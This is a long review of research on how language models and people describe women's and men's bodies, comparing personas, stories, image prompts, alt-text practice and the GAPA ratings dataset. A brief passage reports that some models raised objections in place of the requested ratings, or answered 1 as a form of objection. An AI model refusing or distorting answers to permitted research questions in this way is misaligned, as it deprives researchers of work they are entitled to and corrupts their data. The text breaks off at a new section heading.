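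According to social role theory, stereotypes form when people infer what women and men are like from the jobs and duties they see them perform. In line with this, students who thought that more people had non-traditional jobs in a given year also tended to rate women of that year as physically stronger (correlation of 0.31). However, further analysis didn't show that beliefs about jobs explained the rise in women's strength ratings.

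Results from other countries are mixed. Bosak and colleagues compared Ghana with Brazil, Chile, Germany, Spain and the United States. They correlated the year with the ratings, and a positive correlation means people saw a characteristic as increasing over time.

Correlations for women's masculine personality traits were strongly positive in every country, from 0.62 to 0.83. Correlations for women's masculine physical characteristics ranged from 0.01 in Spain to 0.61 in Brazil. Those for men's masculine physical characteristics ranged from −0.38 in Ghana to 0.38 in Brazil, so Ghanaians expected men to become less muscular and Brazilians expected them to become more muscular.

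Bosak and colleagues made no predictions about physical characteristics because earlier studies were inconsistent too. They suggest that people may see size and strength as biological and therefore slower to change. This would explain small changes in strength ratings, but not why the direction of change differs between countries.

### Attributes that people name themselves

In a study by Ghavami and Peplau (2013), American undergraduates listed, in their own words, attributes of groups defined by race or ethnicity, by gender, or by both, according to *Sexism and Stereotypes*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter. Cheng and colleagues later used the same racial categories for their personas.

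The textbook gives five attributes for each combination of race and gender. The table below shows the physical ones, including clothing, beside words from the models' lists for women of the same group. The words for White women come from the open models that Lutz and colleagues tested, and the rest come from GPT-4.

| Group | Students on men | Students on women | Models on women |
|---|---|---|---|
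| Asian | short | short | petite, delicate, almond-shaped |
| Black | athletic, dark-skinned, tall | big butt, overweight | braids, curls |
| Latine | dark-skinned | curvy, attractive | curves, curvaceous |
| Middle Eastern | bearded, dark-skinned | covered | hijab, abaya |
| White | tall | blond, attractive, small build or petite | blonde, slender |

The students' and models' descriptions match most closely for Latina and Middle Eastern women. Both sets of descriptions call Latina women curvy and mention the covering clothes of Middle Eastern women. Both also call White women blonde and slim.

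The models' use of "petite" partly matches the students' stereotypes. The students described Asian women as "short" and White women as "petite", while GPT-4 and the open models used "petite" for Asian women. Both words can describe the same height, but "petite" also suggests a slim, dainty figure and is usually a compliment.

The students' stereotypes of men also varied by race. The printed attributes include "tall" for Black and White men but "short" for Asian men, so the general belief that men are tall doesn't apply equally to all men. "Bearded" is printed only for Middle Eastern men. All three OpenAI models' lists for men include "beard", but those lists don't separate men by race.

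Eight of the 25 student answers printed for men describe physical attributes, as do nine of the 25 for women. The rest mostly concern personality, ability and status, such as "nerdy", "rich" and "loud". GPT-4's list for women, by contrast, is almost entirely about appearance.

The tasks explain some of this difference. The students described what a group is like, while the models described one imagined person, often in the first person and sometimes in front of a mirror. The textbook also leaves out many of the attributes the students listed, so the full set could have a different balance.

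When the students described a racial group with no gender specified, their answers were closer to those for the group's men than for its women. Of the 15 most common attributes for Black people, 12 were also in the top 15 for Black men, but only five were in the top 15 for Black women. This fits Bailey and colleagues' finding that web text treats the typical person as a man.

Race had a similar effect on the answers about gender, as the students described women and men in general most like White women and White men. American studies that ask about "a typical woman" may therefore mostly measure stereotypes about White women. This could be one reason the feminine words on the rating scales include no counterpart to "overweight" and "big butt", which the students listed for Black women.

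People also have physical stereotypes about groups that few persona studies cover. W. W. Norton cites research in which mainly White American students described trans women as paying close attention to feminine appearance, for example by wearing makeup.

### What people write when they want a picture

Stereotypes in surveys may differ from the ones people use when they write. Asadchy and Schich (2024), in *Descriptions of women are longer than that of men*, studied some 1.8 million prompts for Stable Diffusion, a program that turns text into images. About 10,400 users of the chat platform Discord had written the prompts.

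The researchers sorted the prompts by words such as "man", "boy", "woman" and "girl", and removed any that mentioned both sexes. About 68 per cent of the remaining prompts were for images of women. They then trained a classifier to predict from the other words whether a prompt was for a man or a woman, using equal numbers of each. It was right slightly more than three-quarters of the time, while guessing would be right half the time. Prompts for men and women therefore shared much of their vocabulary, but some words were strong clues to the person's sex.

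For women, the strongest clues about appearance included "beautiful", "sexy", "pretty", "gorgeous", "bikini" and "lips". For men, they included "handsome", "beard", "jaw", "bald" and "old". So people asking for pictures associated lips with women and jaws with men, as the models did in their personas. The rating scales don't include any parts of the face, so they match the personas less closely.

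People used the words "sexy" and "pretty" for beauty, while the OpenAI models used more literary words such as "radiant", "captivating" and "elegant". People also used "handsome" for men, a word that isn't on any of the three models' lists.

Asadchy and Schich also conclude that prompts for men contain more words about strength and power, including "iron", "burning", "lion" and "god". But "iron" and "burning" may be misleading, because a search for prompts containing "man" would also find the superhero Iron Man and the Burning Man festival. Similarly, "pearl" could come from requests for pictures in the style of Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring*. Reading a sample of the prompts for each word would show how often this happened. The researchers read a selection of prompts but don't discuss these possibilities.

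Researchers found that prompts for women were typically longer, but they don't say by how much. Markedness would predict longer descriptions of women if people felt that women needed more explanation. However, the prompts also contain artists' names and lighting instructions, so the extra words may not be about women's bodies.

People also write these prompts to get a certain image, and they often reuse prompts that worked for others, so a phrase can become popular without many people thinking of it independently. The users were early adopters and probably young, and the data don't include their gender. The study is good evidence of what this community wanted to see, but weaker evidence of how people in general describe men and women.

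### The unflattering features

The clearest difference between people and models is that people mention more features that few would consider compliments. The rating scales include "heavyset" for men. The undergraduates listed "overweight" for Black women, "short" for Asian men and women, and "hairy" for Middle Eastern people. People who wanted pictures of men asked for "bald" and "old" men. The three OpenAI models' lists for men and women include none of these words except "short", which probably describes men's hair there.

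Cheng and colleagues found a similar difference between texts that people and models wrote in response to the same kind of request. The human texts contained a wider range of the stereotypical words from Ghavami and Peplau's study, while the models' texts contained only the complimentary ones. Most of the words missing from the models' texts, such as "poor" and "uneducated", don't concern bodies, so the comparison is stronger evidence for the general pattern than for any claim about weight or baldness.

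The models' lists leave out words used equally often for men and women, so the only way to tell whether the models avoid the subject of weight is to count the personas that mention it.

Some of the difference probably comes from the tasks. Undergraduates listing a group's attributes can repeat an insult they have heard without believing it or applying it to anyone in particular. A model writing in the first person as an imagined woman is producing a self-description, and people describing themselves to strangers don't usually start with their least flattering features either.

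## Do models stereotype more than human writers do?

In a comparison of nearly half a million short stories, GPT-3.5 wrote less about its characters' looks than people did, but the gap between female and male characters was slightly larger in its stories than in people's. Models' texts also vary less than people's. Of these findings, the lower variety has the most support, and the larger gap between women and men is the least certain.

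### What a fair comparison needs

To compare stereotyping by models and people, researchers should give both the same prompt and score their texts in the same way. Ghavami and Peplau's study doesn't meet the first condition, because its undergraduates listed beliefs about groups instead of responding to a prompt that models also received.

Whether models appear more biased than people also depends on which human writers they are compared with. *Man Made Language Models?* (2025) measured how often models and people use masculine words for people in general. The models did so more often than the writers of one human dataset and about as often as the writers of another.

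A model could match human writers exactly and still stereotype, because human writing contains gender stereotypes too. In *Shirtless and Dangerous*, Fast, Vachovsky and Bernstein (2016) studied 1.8 billion words of amateur fiction from the website Wattpad and found stereotypes such as dominant men and submissive women in nearly every genre. Female authors wrote them as often as male authors did. Wan found that physical descriptions also differed with the character's gender in 100 works of fiction from before 1923.

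People also write differently about themselves than about others. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, collected answers from 3,200 people and from four models of 2023. Some people answered as members of their own group, such as women, and others imitated a member of a group they didn't belong to. When the models answered political questions as women, their answers were significantly closer to the imitations than to women's own answers in 26 of 48 statistical comparisons.

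The same distinction applies to personas, although none of those questions concerned appearance. If a model writes more stereotyped self-descriptions "as a woman" than real women do, it may only be doing what a man would do with the same request. To find out whether the model stereotypes more than a person doing the same task, researchers need texts by people who are also imagining someone else.

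Finally, researchers have to make sure that people wrote the human texts. This is easy for stories from before 2020 but harder now. In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) discarded 90 of 846 responses because they failed checks for copied or AI-written text.

### How much do they write about looks?

Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz (2024), in *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset*, used stories from a Reddit forum where users write stories based on prompts that others post. An earlier project had collected 272,600 of these stories. Huang and colleagues gave 97,219 of the same prompts to GPT-3.5, which wrote 206,226 stories. They asked for 500 words and told the model to write as a Reddit user who wanted upvotes.

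Software identified each story's protagonist by grouping the names and pronouns that referred to the same character and picking the character with the most mentions. The protagonist counted as male if all their pronouns were forms of "he" and female if all were forms of "she". The comparison of women and men leaves out stories told mainly in the first or second person and stories whose protagonist had mixed pronouns.

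The researchers then used COMeT, a model that reads a sentence and produces short phrases about the people in it. For example, it described a time-travelling professor as "intelligent", "educated" and "nervous". They compared each phrase with a list $L$ of words related to beauty and sex, such as "dashing", "sexy" and "charming". If $e(t)$ is the embedding of a phrase $t$, its appearance score is its average similarity to the words on the list:

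$$S(t) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l \in L}\cos\big(e(t), e(l)\big)$$

A story's score is the average of its phrases' scores. The researchers rescaled the story scores so that the average across all stories, human-written and model-written, is 0 and the standard deviation is 1.

| Protagonist | Human stories: average (standard deviation) | GPT-3.5 stories: average (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.22 (0.99) | −0.33 (0.79) |
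| Female | 0.36 (1.04) | −0.13 (0.82) |
| Difference | 0.14 | 0.20 |

GPT-3.5 wrote less about looks than human writers did, for both women and men. Even its female protagonists scored well below the human writers' male protagonists on appearance. The model's stories were shorter, but that doesn't explain the difference, because the score is an average, not a count.

The word list may explain part of this result. The list combines beauty with sex, and OpenAI trained its models to avoid sexual content, so GPT-3.5 could score low without avoiding other descriptions of looks. The list also barely covers height, beards or broad shoulders. The scores therefore measure attractiveness more than physical description in general, and they miss most of the words that distinguish men in the persona studies.

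The low scores are consistent with the finding that GPT-4's distinctive words for women were almost entirely about appearance. A persona prompt requires a description of someone, while a writer can respond to a prompt about a hatching moon without describing what anyone looks like.

For personas, however, Cheng and colleagues found more stereotyping in the models' texts than in people's. The human texts came from an earlier study in which Black and White Americans, with an average age of 30, described themselves both as they were and as a person of the other race. Cheng and colleagues measured stereotyping as the share of words that appeared on Ghavami and Peplau's lists of stereotypes about Black and White people.

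This doesn't settle the question for gender, because the lists concern race and the prompts that people received named no gender. The count also depends on how much a writer says about bodies. With "tall" and "athletic" on the list for Black people, a text about someone's build will score higher than one about their job, even if neither exaggerates. Part of the result may be due to models writing more physical description than people do when the prompt asks for a self-portrait, but confirming that would require a count of all physical descriptors.

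### How large is the difference between women and men?

In the Reddit comparison, the gap in appearance scores between female and male protagonists was 0.20 for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 for human writers. Huang and colleagues report that each gap is statistically significant, but they don't test whether the difference between the two gaps is.

Readers can't test whether the difference of 0.06 between the gaps could be due to chance, because the paper doesn't give the number of stories with male and female protagonists. If there were 10,000 stories in each of the four groups, the difference would be about 3.3 times its standard error, which chance would rarely produce. With 3,000 in each, it would be only 1.8 times, just short of the usual cutoff for statistical significance. Both calculations treat the stories as independent, although many share a prompt.

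The researchers also scored how positive, active, dominant, powerful and intellectual each protagonist seemed, and the gap between women and men was larger in GPT-3.5's stories on all five measures.

| Measure | Higher for | Gap, human stories | Gap, GPT-3.5 stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Women | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Positive tone | Women | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Activity | Men | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Dominance | Men | 0.06 | 0.08 |
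| Power | Men | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Intellect | Men | 0.04 | 0.07 |

The agreement among these six results makes it less likely that the larger gap in appearance is an accident. The results aren't all independent, though, because dominance and power are nearly the same idea.

All the gaps are small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random human-written story about a woman scores higher on appearance than a random one about a man 54 per cent of the time. The figure is 57 per cent for GPT-3.5, and would be 50 per cent if there were no difference between the sexes. Someone reading a few stories would be unlikely to notice either gap.

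The gaps may also reflect which stories had male or female protagonists. People and GPT-3.5 both chose their protagonists, so the stories about women came from a different mix of prompts than the stories about men. GPT-3.5 usually kept to the gender that a prompt suggested, while people departed from it more often. Suppose people sometimes made the soldier in a war story a woman and GPT-3.5 never did. War stories probably contain little about beauty, so this would lower the human score for women and narrow the human gap, even if people and GPT-3.5 described every soldier the same way.

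COMeT could add its own bias. If it tends to produce "pretty" for stories about women, it will widen the gender gap in both the human-written and the model-written stories. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only the verbs and adjectives that the stories apply to the protagonist. Women still scored higher on appearance in both sets of stories.

Beguš (2023), in *Experimental Narratives*, compared human and model stories about a much narrower subject. In the prompts, someone creates an artificial human, and either the creator or another person falls in love with it. The prompts didn't specify anyone's gender. In June 2019, 250 American crowdworkers continued the story, and in March 2023 GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote 80 continuations.

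GPT's stories attributed intelligence to female and male artificial humans 21 times each, but attributed beauty to female ones 19 times and to male ones 3 times. These counts overstate the difference, because only 18 of the 80 stories (22.5 per cent) had male artificial humans. But even if the other 62 stories all had a female one, and each count refers to a different character, beauty came up for about 31 per cent of the women and 17 per cent of the men. The real gap is probably wider, since GPT-3.5 left many characters without a gender.

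GPT described only four artificial humans in physical detail. The women have "flowing auburn hair", "delicate features" and "captivating beauty", and the man has "chiseled features". The first word of each phrase is also on the persona lists for the same gender.

Beguš shows people's descriptions only as word clouds, in which more frequent words are larger, so we can't tell whether people did the same. Beguš considers the clouds for female and male artificial humans interchangeable, apart from "beautiful" and "handsome". This suggests a smaller gap among the human writers, but Beguš's impression of the clouds can't be compared with a count.

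In other respects, GPT's stories were less traditional than the human ones. A woman created the artificial human in 25 per cent of GPT's stories, compared with 10 per cent of the human stories, and same-sex relationships were also more common. So a model can give women a wider range of roles than human writers do and still describe women and men in stereotyped ways.

In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, Ostrow and Lopez asked 97 people and three models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 2) the same survey questions about how society sees seven groups, including women, men and non-binary people. People, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 all rated women highest for warmth and men highest for competence, while Gemini's pattern was different.

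The researchers also asked people and the three models for keywords. None of the five most frequent keywords for women was about looks in any group's answers, and for men only "strong" could describe a body. But when the models wrote stories and descriptions of individuals, "shoulders" was among the five most distinctive words for men in all three models' writing. The five for women included "waist" and "beautiful" for Llama 2 and "grace" for Gemini.

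A survey about groups can miss stereotypes about looks that appear when a writer portrays someone. The same may be true of people, but the participants in this study wrote no stories, so the study can't show whether their portrayals would have differed more or less by gender than the models' did. The models' texts also matched the survey less closely than the models' keywords did, and for most groups the texts contained more words for warmth than for competence.

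Together, these studies give modest evidence that GPT-3.5 exaggerated the difference in how much stories focus on women's and men's attractiveness. They provide little information on build, height or faces, and GPT-3.5 is far behind the models of late 2026.

### How varied are the descriptions?

In the Reddit comparison, GPT-3.5's stories varied less than people's in how much they dwelt on a character's looks, with standard deviations about a fifth smaller. This is partly to be expected, because many people wrote the human stories, while a single model with a single set of instructions wrote the others. Huang and colleagues add that a rigorous test would need more than the two or three stories per prompt they had from each source.

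GPT-3.5's scores varied about as much for women as for men. Earlier studies found that models' texts about women were more alike than their texts about men, but those studies measured the meaning of whole texts. A model could vary how much it writes about women's looks and still describe those looks in similar ways, such as by giving most of the women long, flowing hair.

Models also express a narrower range of judgments. The personas that Cheng and colleagues collected contained none of the insulting words on the list of stereotypes about Black people, and Ostrow and Lopez's survey shows a similar pattern for gender. People's most frequent keywords for women included "weak" and "insecure", and for men they included "aggressive". None was among the models' top five for the same group. The models repeated fewer insults than people did, which counts in their favour, but they also left out much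 of what people say.

Wang and colleagues measured variety directly, using 100 answers to each question from each group and model. By nearly every measure, the models' answers were less varied than those of people from the same group. When the researchers sorted the answers into five options, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of them.

They then tried raising GPT-4's temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more probable. At the highest setting, the model used as many different words as people did, but only because it had begun to write nonsense. Its answers still covered a narrower range of meanings than the human answers.

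Two studies suggest that readers would find model-written characters more conventional than human-written ones. In *The Impostor is Among Us*, Lazik, Katins and colleagues (2025) showed 54 people ten personas written by experts in human-computer interaction and ten written by GPT-4o. They rated GPT-4o's personas as more stereotypical and more positive. However, they also had to guess which personas were written by an AI, and people who suspect that a persona is AI-written may be quicker to call it stereotypical.

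*CASPER in the Machine* (Brei, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 human stories with 4,400 by eight models and found the models' protagonists more stylized, meaning idealised or exaggerated. The models worked from different prompts than the human authors did. A model wrote these prompts by summarising each human story, so the other models started from an outline that lacked most of the original's detail.

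Narayanan Venkit and colleagues tested somewhat newer models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5. They asked 126 Americans six questions about themselves, such as what an average day is like, and had the models answer as people with the same characteristics. They measured variety by the average distance between the texts' embeddings. The human answers scored 1.910. The models' answers scored 1.621 when the prompt gave only a person's race, and 1.713 when it also gave age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status. (The formula in the paper can't produce averages much above 1, so the researchers probably doubled it, which wouldn't affect the comparison.)

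Some of the sameness therefore comes from prompts that contain almost no detail, but a full profile closed only about a third of the gap.

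## Do physical details signal gender when no gender is named?

Many physical details do signal gender, at least to American readers. In the GAPA study, the most detailed research on this question, people linked 53 per cent of 316 physical phrases significantly more with one gender than with the others. Language models partly share these associations. The finding complicates the common advice to leave out "man" and "woman" when describing strangers and describe only what is visible.

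### The advice to describe what is visible

The advice comes mainly from work on alt text, the short descriptions of pictures that screen-reader software reads aloud to blind people. Someone describing a photograph of a stranger can see a beard or a dress but doesn't know how the person identifies. *Guidelines for Image Description*, from the New York design museum Cooper Hewitt, tells writers to describe gender only where it is "clearly performed and/or verifiable", and otherwise to write "person" and describe the person's features. The Sam Fox School's *Writing Alternative Text and Image Descriptions* recommends describing hair colour, height and clothing, and warns against assuming gender.

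Technology companies adopted similar rules. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) reports that Facebook started its automatic alt text with the 200 concepts that people most often picked out in a sample of photographs. It then removed 103 of them, including "man" and "woman", but kept "beard" and "jewelry". Google's image-labelling service switched from gender labels to "person" in 2020. VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API* quotes a spokesperson's explanation: "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance".

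Many of the people most affected by such descriptions support the advice. In *It's Complicated*, Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021) interviewed 25 screen-reader users who were also non-binary, transgender, Black, Indigenous or people of colour. When a describer can't confirm someone's identity, 24 of them considered concrete visual details more appropriate than identity labels. But two thought that sighted describers who make assumptions about identity should share those assumptions, and a few non-binary and transgender participants wanted descriptions to state their gender correctly.

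In the American Anthropological Association's example of the change in wording, "Nell, a white woman with short black hair" becomes "Nell, a light-skinned person with short black hair". The new version drops "woman" but keeps the name Nell, which most English speakers would take to be a woman's.

Wan, Lin and Kreiss, who carried out the GAPA study, argue that the advice rests on an untested assumption that physical descriptions are neutral. Not all of its supporters assume this. Cooper Hewitt concedes that descriptions of features "inadvertently tend to indicate masculine or feminine characteristics". For Hanley and colleagues, the advantage is that blind readers can draw their own conclusions, as sighted people do, without a company publicly assigning a gender to the person in the picture. Evidence that details signal gender is a bigger problem for someone who wants a text without gender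 in it than for someone who wants blind readers to have the same clues as everyone else.

A sighted person sees many such clues at once, while a blind reader may get only the two or three that a description includes, so each counts for more. Hanley and colleagues give the example of alt text that contains only "person" and "red nail polish", from which a reader may conclude too much about gender.

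Leaving out all such details doesn't guarantee neutrality either. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Identity and Inclusion in Alt Text* warns that readers may picture "a person" as whoever they regard as normal.

### How models describe people in pictures

Some models that accept images use neutral wording when they describe a person whose gender isn't visible. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) tested four openly available models on pictures of people at work whose gender was impossible to see, such as a worker in full gear. The test used 60 pictures for each of 15 occupations. When asked what the person was doing, three models used neutral wording almost every time. The fourth, LLaVA, sometimes assumed the person was a man, as it did for 80 per cent of the delivery drivers and 57 per cent of the cleaners.

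The researchers then asked for a one-word guess, male or female. Every model guessed "male" for at least 88 per cent of the hairdressers, although 92 per cent of American hairdressers are women. All four models guessed "female" for most workers in only one occupation, makeup artist. The question left no room for "I can't tell", so the answers don't show that the models were describing a man when they wrote "person". They do show that the models fall back on "male" when they have to choose, and male is also the default gender in web text.

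Clothing also affected the models' internal processing. A model represents each patch of a picture as a set of numbers. Marin-Llobet and colleagues found the 20 words closest to each patch's numbers in a list of male and female terms, such as "father" and "mother". They scored each patch from −1 (all male words) to 1 (all female words), so a patch with 14 male and 6 female words would score (6 − 14)/20, or −0.4. Changing the clothes from blue to pink substantially weakened the association with men.

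Photographs of real people contain many more clues. In *How LLMs See People*, Roxo, Marcos and Gonçalves (2026) gave two models randomly chosen photographs of celebrities and asked for the most detailed and objective description possible, with no assumptions beyond what was visible. They collected 300 descriptions from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL and 1,000 from Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, each of a different person.

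Qwen rarely mentioned gender. Its most frequent words, excluding common ones such as "the", were "hair", "posture", "body", "accessories" and "wearing". Llama's were "hair", "woman", "man", "face" and "dark". The prompt asked for posture, clothing and accessories, so Qwen's frequent use of related words reflects the request. Hair was a major theme for both models, although the prompt didn't mention it.

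The researchers also used software to group words that often occurred close together. In Llama's descriptions, "woman" was grouped with "elegance" and "attire", and "man" with "face" and "shoulders". These groups resemble the word lists from personas, but they also contain words about photography, such as "portrait" and "background". Roxo and colleagues didn't compare the descriptions of men with those of women, so their results can't show whether either model mentioned lips more often for women or jaws more often for men.

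When the researchers asked Qwen directly about gender, it often answered cautiously. In their example, it replied that the person appeared to be male, citing the short hair, facial structure and clothing style. Qwen also describes hair, faces and clothes when it leaves gender out, so its neutral descriptions may contain enough detail for a reader to make the same guess.

### How the GAPA study measured associations

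GAPA, short for Gender Associations of Physical Attributes, is the dataset that Wan and her co-authors built to find out what readers associate with such details. It contains 316 phrases from three sources:

- GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 supplied 170, mostly an adjective and a noun, such as "a chiseled jawline".
- Another 50 came from people who looked at pictures of faces that combined typically masculine and feminine features. They decided which gender each face suggested most, then listed the features that had led them to that answer.
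- The remaining 96 came from six popular novels, including *Twilight* and the first Harry Potter book, with 16 from each.

The researchers then asked 304 American adults to rate how likely someone is to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person has each feature, from 1 (not at all likely) to 7 (extremely likely). Each participant saw a given phrase with only one of the three genders, which discouraged direct comparisons. For example, someone who rated "broad shoulders" for a man never rated it for a woman.

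The researchers calculated two measures from the 14,706 ratings. Gender association is a phrase's average rating for one gender. Gender distinctiveness is the gap between the phrase's highest and second-highest average ratings. This table uses invented ratings to show how the two measures differ.

| Phrase | Man | Woman | Non-binary person | Distinctiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a chiseled jawline | 5.9 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
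| brown eyes | 6.0 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 0.1 |
| long eyelashes | 2.8 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 0.6 |

"Brown eyes" is strongly associated with all three genders, so it gives almost no information about a person's gender. "A chiseled jawline" is less strongly associated with men than "brown eyes" is, but it is far more distinctive. The third row shows a weakness of the measure. "Long eyelashes" scores only 0.6 because the ratings for women and non-binary people are close, yet a reader could be fairly confident that the phrase doesn't describe a man.

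### What readers associated with each gender

Participants rated 53 per cent of the phrases significantly higher for one gender than for the others, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance. The other 47 per cent aren't necessarily neutral. Each phrase had only about 15 ratings per gender, so a difference of less than about one point on the seven-point scale would usually not be statistically significant.

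Most of the clear differences were between women and men. When a phrase's average for non-binary people fell between those for women and men, the difference was significant about 70 per cent of the time. Phrases that averaged highest for non-binary people were the rarest, and few of those differences were significant. Participants also agreed least about non-binary people, possibly because Americans have no widely shared idea of what a non-binary person looks like.

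The results also depended on where the phrases came from.

| Source of phrases | Phrases | Ratings | Average for men | Average for women | Average for non-binary people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 170 | 8,406 | 4.25 | 4.71 | 4.07 |
| Novels | 96 | 4,000 | 4.38 | 4.24 | 3.76 |
| People looking at faces | 50 | 2,300 | 4.27 | 4.20 | 4.05 |
| All | 316 | 14,706 | 4.29 | 4.50 | 3.98 |

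(The paper's summary of the dataset gives the ratings for the last two sources the other way round, but its breakdown by gender adds up to the numbers here.)

Overall, the phrases were more strongly associated with women than with men, but only because of the phrases that models supplied. In the other two sets, the average association was slightly stronger for men. GPT-4o and Gemini may therefore tend to choose features that people mention more often about women, even when they are listing features and not describing anyone.

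The 53 per cent figure would also change with a different mix of phrases. For phrases from people who looked at faces, the ratings for men and women correlated at −0.61, so a phrase that suited one gender tended not to suit the other. This is expected because those people were listing the features they had used to judge a face's gender. For phrases from novels, the correlation was 0.27, so a phrase that seemed likely for a man tended to seem likely for a woman too. An ordinary description probably contains both kinds of detail.

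### From a phrase to a guess about gender

The participants judged how likely people are to mention a feature, given someone's gender. A reader of a neutral description has the opposite problem, because the features are known and the gender isn't. Bayes' rule connects the two. If $d$ is a detail, $W$ a woman and $M$ a man,

$$\frac{P(W \mid d)}{P(M \mid d)} = \frac{P(W)}{P(M)} \times \frac{P(d \mid W)}{P(d \mid M)}$$

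Suppose writers mention soft features for 10 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men (these numbers are invented). A reader who starts with even odds and then sees soft features mentioned should put the odds that the person is a woman at 2 to 1, a probability of 67 per cent. Three independent details of this strength would raise the odds to 8 to 1, or 89 per cent. A description can therefore strongly suggest someone's gender even if each detail in it is only weak evidence.

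Real details aren't independent, so the odds may rise more slowly. If people with long hair are also more likely to wear earrings, the earrings add less once the reader knows about the hair. Details can also change each other's meaning. Hanley and colleagues point out that long hair and a guitar together may suggest a different gender than long hair alone. The GAPA participants rated every phrase in isolation, so their ratings don't measure the effect of such combinations. Their seven-point ratings also aren't probabilities, so they can't be used directly in the formula.

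Cheng and colleagues' classifier identified a persona's group from text without pronouns or labels, which is some evidence that a whole text can signal gender. But the classifier could use hobbies and personality as well as looks, and because it was trained on hundreds of personas, it may rely on clues that a human reader would miss.

The GAPA question also mixes stereotypes with base rates, since "a long beard" can get a high rating for men just because most people with beards are men. This makes GAPA a poor measure of readers' prejudice, but it is much less of a problem for judging whether a detail signals gender, because the phrase will make readers think of a man whether or not the association is accurate. The ratings come only from Americans, and some associations, such as those with long hair or jewellery, could differ elsewhere.

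### Do models make the same associations?

Wan and her co-authors asked 16 language models almost the same question and told them to answer with a single number. They correlated each model's ratings with the human averages. A correlation of 1 means the model's ratings rise and fall exactly in step with people's, and 0 means there is no such relationship.

Even a perfect model would score below 1, because an average of about 15 people's ratings is partly a matter of who happened to take part. The researchers therefore worked out two human benchmarks. For a typical rater, they correlated each participant's ratings with the average of everyone else's, then averaged the results. The other benchmark is the score of an ideal model that knows what the whole population would answer on average. If $\sigma_\tau^2$ is the variance between phrases in these true averages, $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the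 variance between people who rate the same phrase, and $k$ is the number of raters, that score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_\tau^2}{\sigma_\tau^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 / k}}$$

If the variance were 1 between phrases and 2.5 between people (invented figures), then with 16 raters the ideal model would score 0.93 and a typical rater only about 0.5. A model can therefore match the average rating better than most individual raters do and still be well short of the maximum.

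Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 agreed most closely with people, with an average correlation of 0.669 across the three genders. OpenAI's openly available GPT-OSS-20B agreed least, at 0.173. As a group, private models did only slightly better than open ones.

The models also gave more ratings between 3 and 5 than people did, and fewer 6s and 7s. Correlation doesn't detect this. If people rate three phrases 1, 4 and 7 and a model rates them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is perfect, but the differences between the model's ratings are only a third as large. Instruction tuning generally brought the models' ratings closer to people's without consistently improving the correlation.

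Wan and her co-authors conclude that models match human participants less well on men than on women or non-binary people. The detailed results, which cover nine of the models, only partly support this. All nine had a lower correlation for men than for women, but their lowest was for non-binary people. GPT-4o, for example, scored 0.74 for women, 0.63 for men and 0.57 for non-binary people. The conclusion makes more sense when each correlation is compared with its human benchmark, which is also lowest for non-binary people because the participants agreed least about them.

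Some models generated objections instead of answers, mostly when the question concerned non-binary people. One response was that non-binary people "can have any eye shape, just like anyone else". This is equally true of women and men, but the models seldom included it in responses about them. Nearly all the objections came from Gemini 3 Flash and instruction-tuned open models. Base models rarely produced them, so post-training is the likely cause.

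Some models objected by answering 1 ("not at all likely"). Anyone who reads only the numbers could mistake this for a belief that non-binary people lack the feature.

### Characters in older novels

Collecting human ratings for every phrase in a library of novels would be impractical, so the researchers trained a model to predict them. They fine-tuned OLMo 2, an open base model with 7 billion parameters, on sentences such as "a woman has broad shoulders", each paired with its average human rating. On phrases it hadn't seen, its predictions had a correlation of 0.764 with people's ratings and a typical error of 0.63 points.

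They applied it to LitBank, a collection of 100 works of English-language fiction from before 1923. GPT-4o-mini extracted the physical descriptions, removed the pronouns and recorded each character's gender. The predictor then estimated how strongly today's readers would associate each phrase with women, men and non-binary people.

Phrases that described male characters had a stronger predicted association with men than with women, and phrases that described female characters had a stronger one with women. The two sets were about equally distinctive, so these writers' descriptions of men's bodies were about as gendered as their descriptions of women's. This is some evidence against the idea that writers treat men as a default that needs little description, although the measure doesn't show how often they described each gender.

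The author's gender made a difference only for male characters. Phrases that male authors used for men had an average predicted association with women of 4.06, compared with 4.22 for phrases that female authors used. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.03), but it is one of several that the researchers examined, and it is small, much smaller than the predictor's typical error. Averaging over many phrases would largely cancel out random errors, but not a consistent mistake about old-fashioned wording.

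The extraction probably made the descriptions look less gendered than they are. GPT-4o-mini had instructions to ignore clothes and to skip any body part without an adjective, so it would extract "a long beard" but not "a beard". The ratings reflect how Americans today would read these phrases, and the authors or their first readers may have understood them differently.

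## Why do models write this way, and what changes it?

Models probably pick up gendered ways of describing bodies from the text they learn from, and later training changes how they portray each gender. Naming a gender in the prompt widens some differences, but models describe women and men differently even without it. Most of the experiments behind this explanation measured occupations, tone or variety, so applying it to bodies is largely inference. Rewording the prompt is the remedy with the best evidence, while refusals, counter-stereotypes and neutral wording all have side effects.

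Cheng and colleagues could not separate the causes for the models they studied because OpenAI did not disclose how it tried to reduce bias. Openly published models allow better tests because researchers can inspect the training data and compare versions from different stages of training.

### Gendered description in the training text

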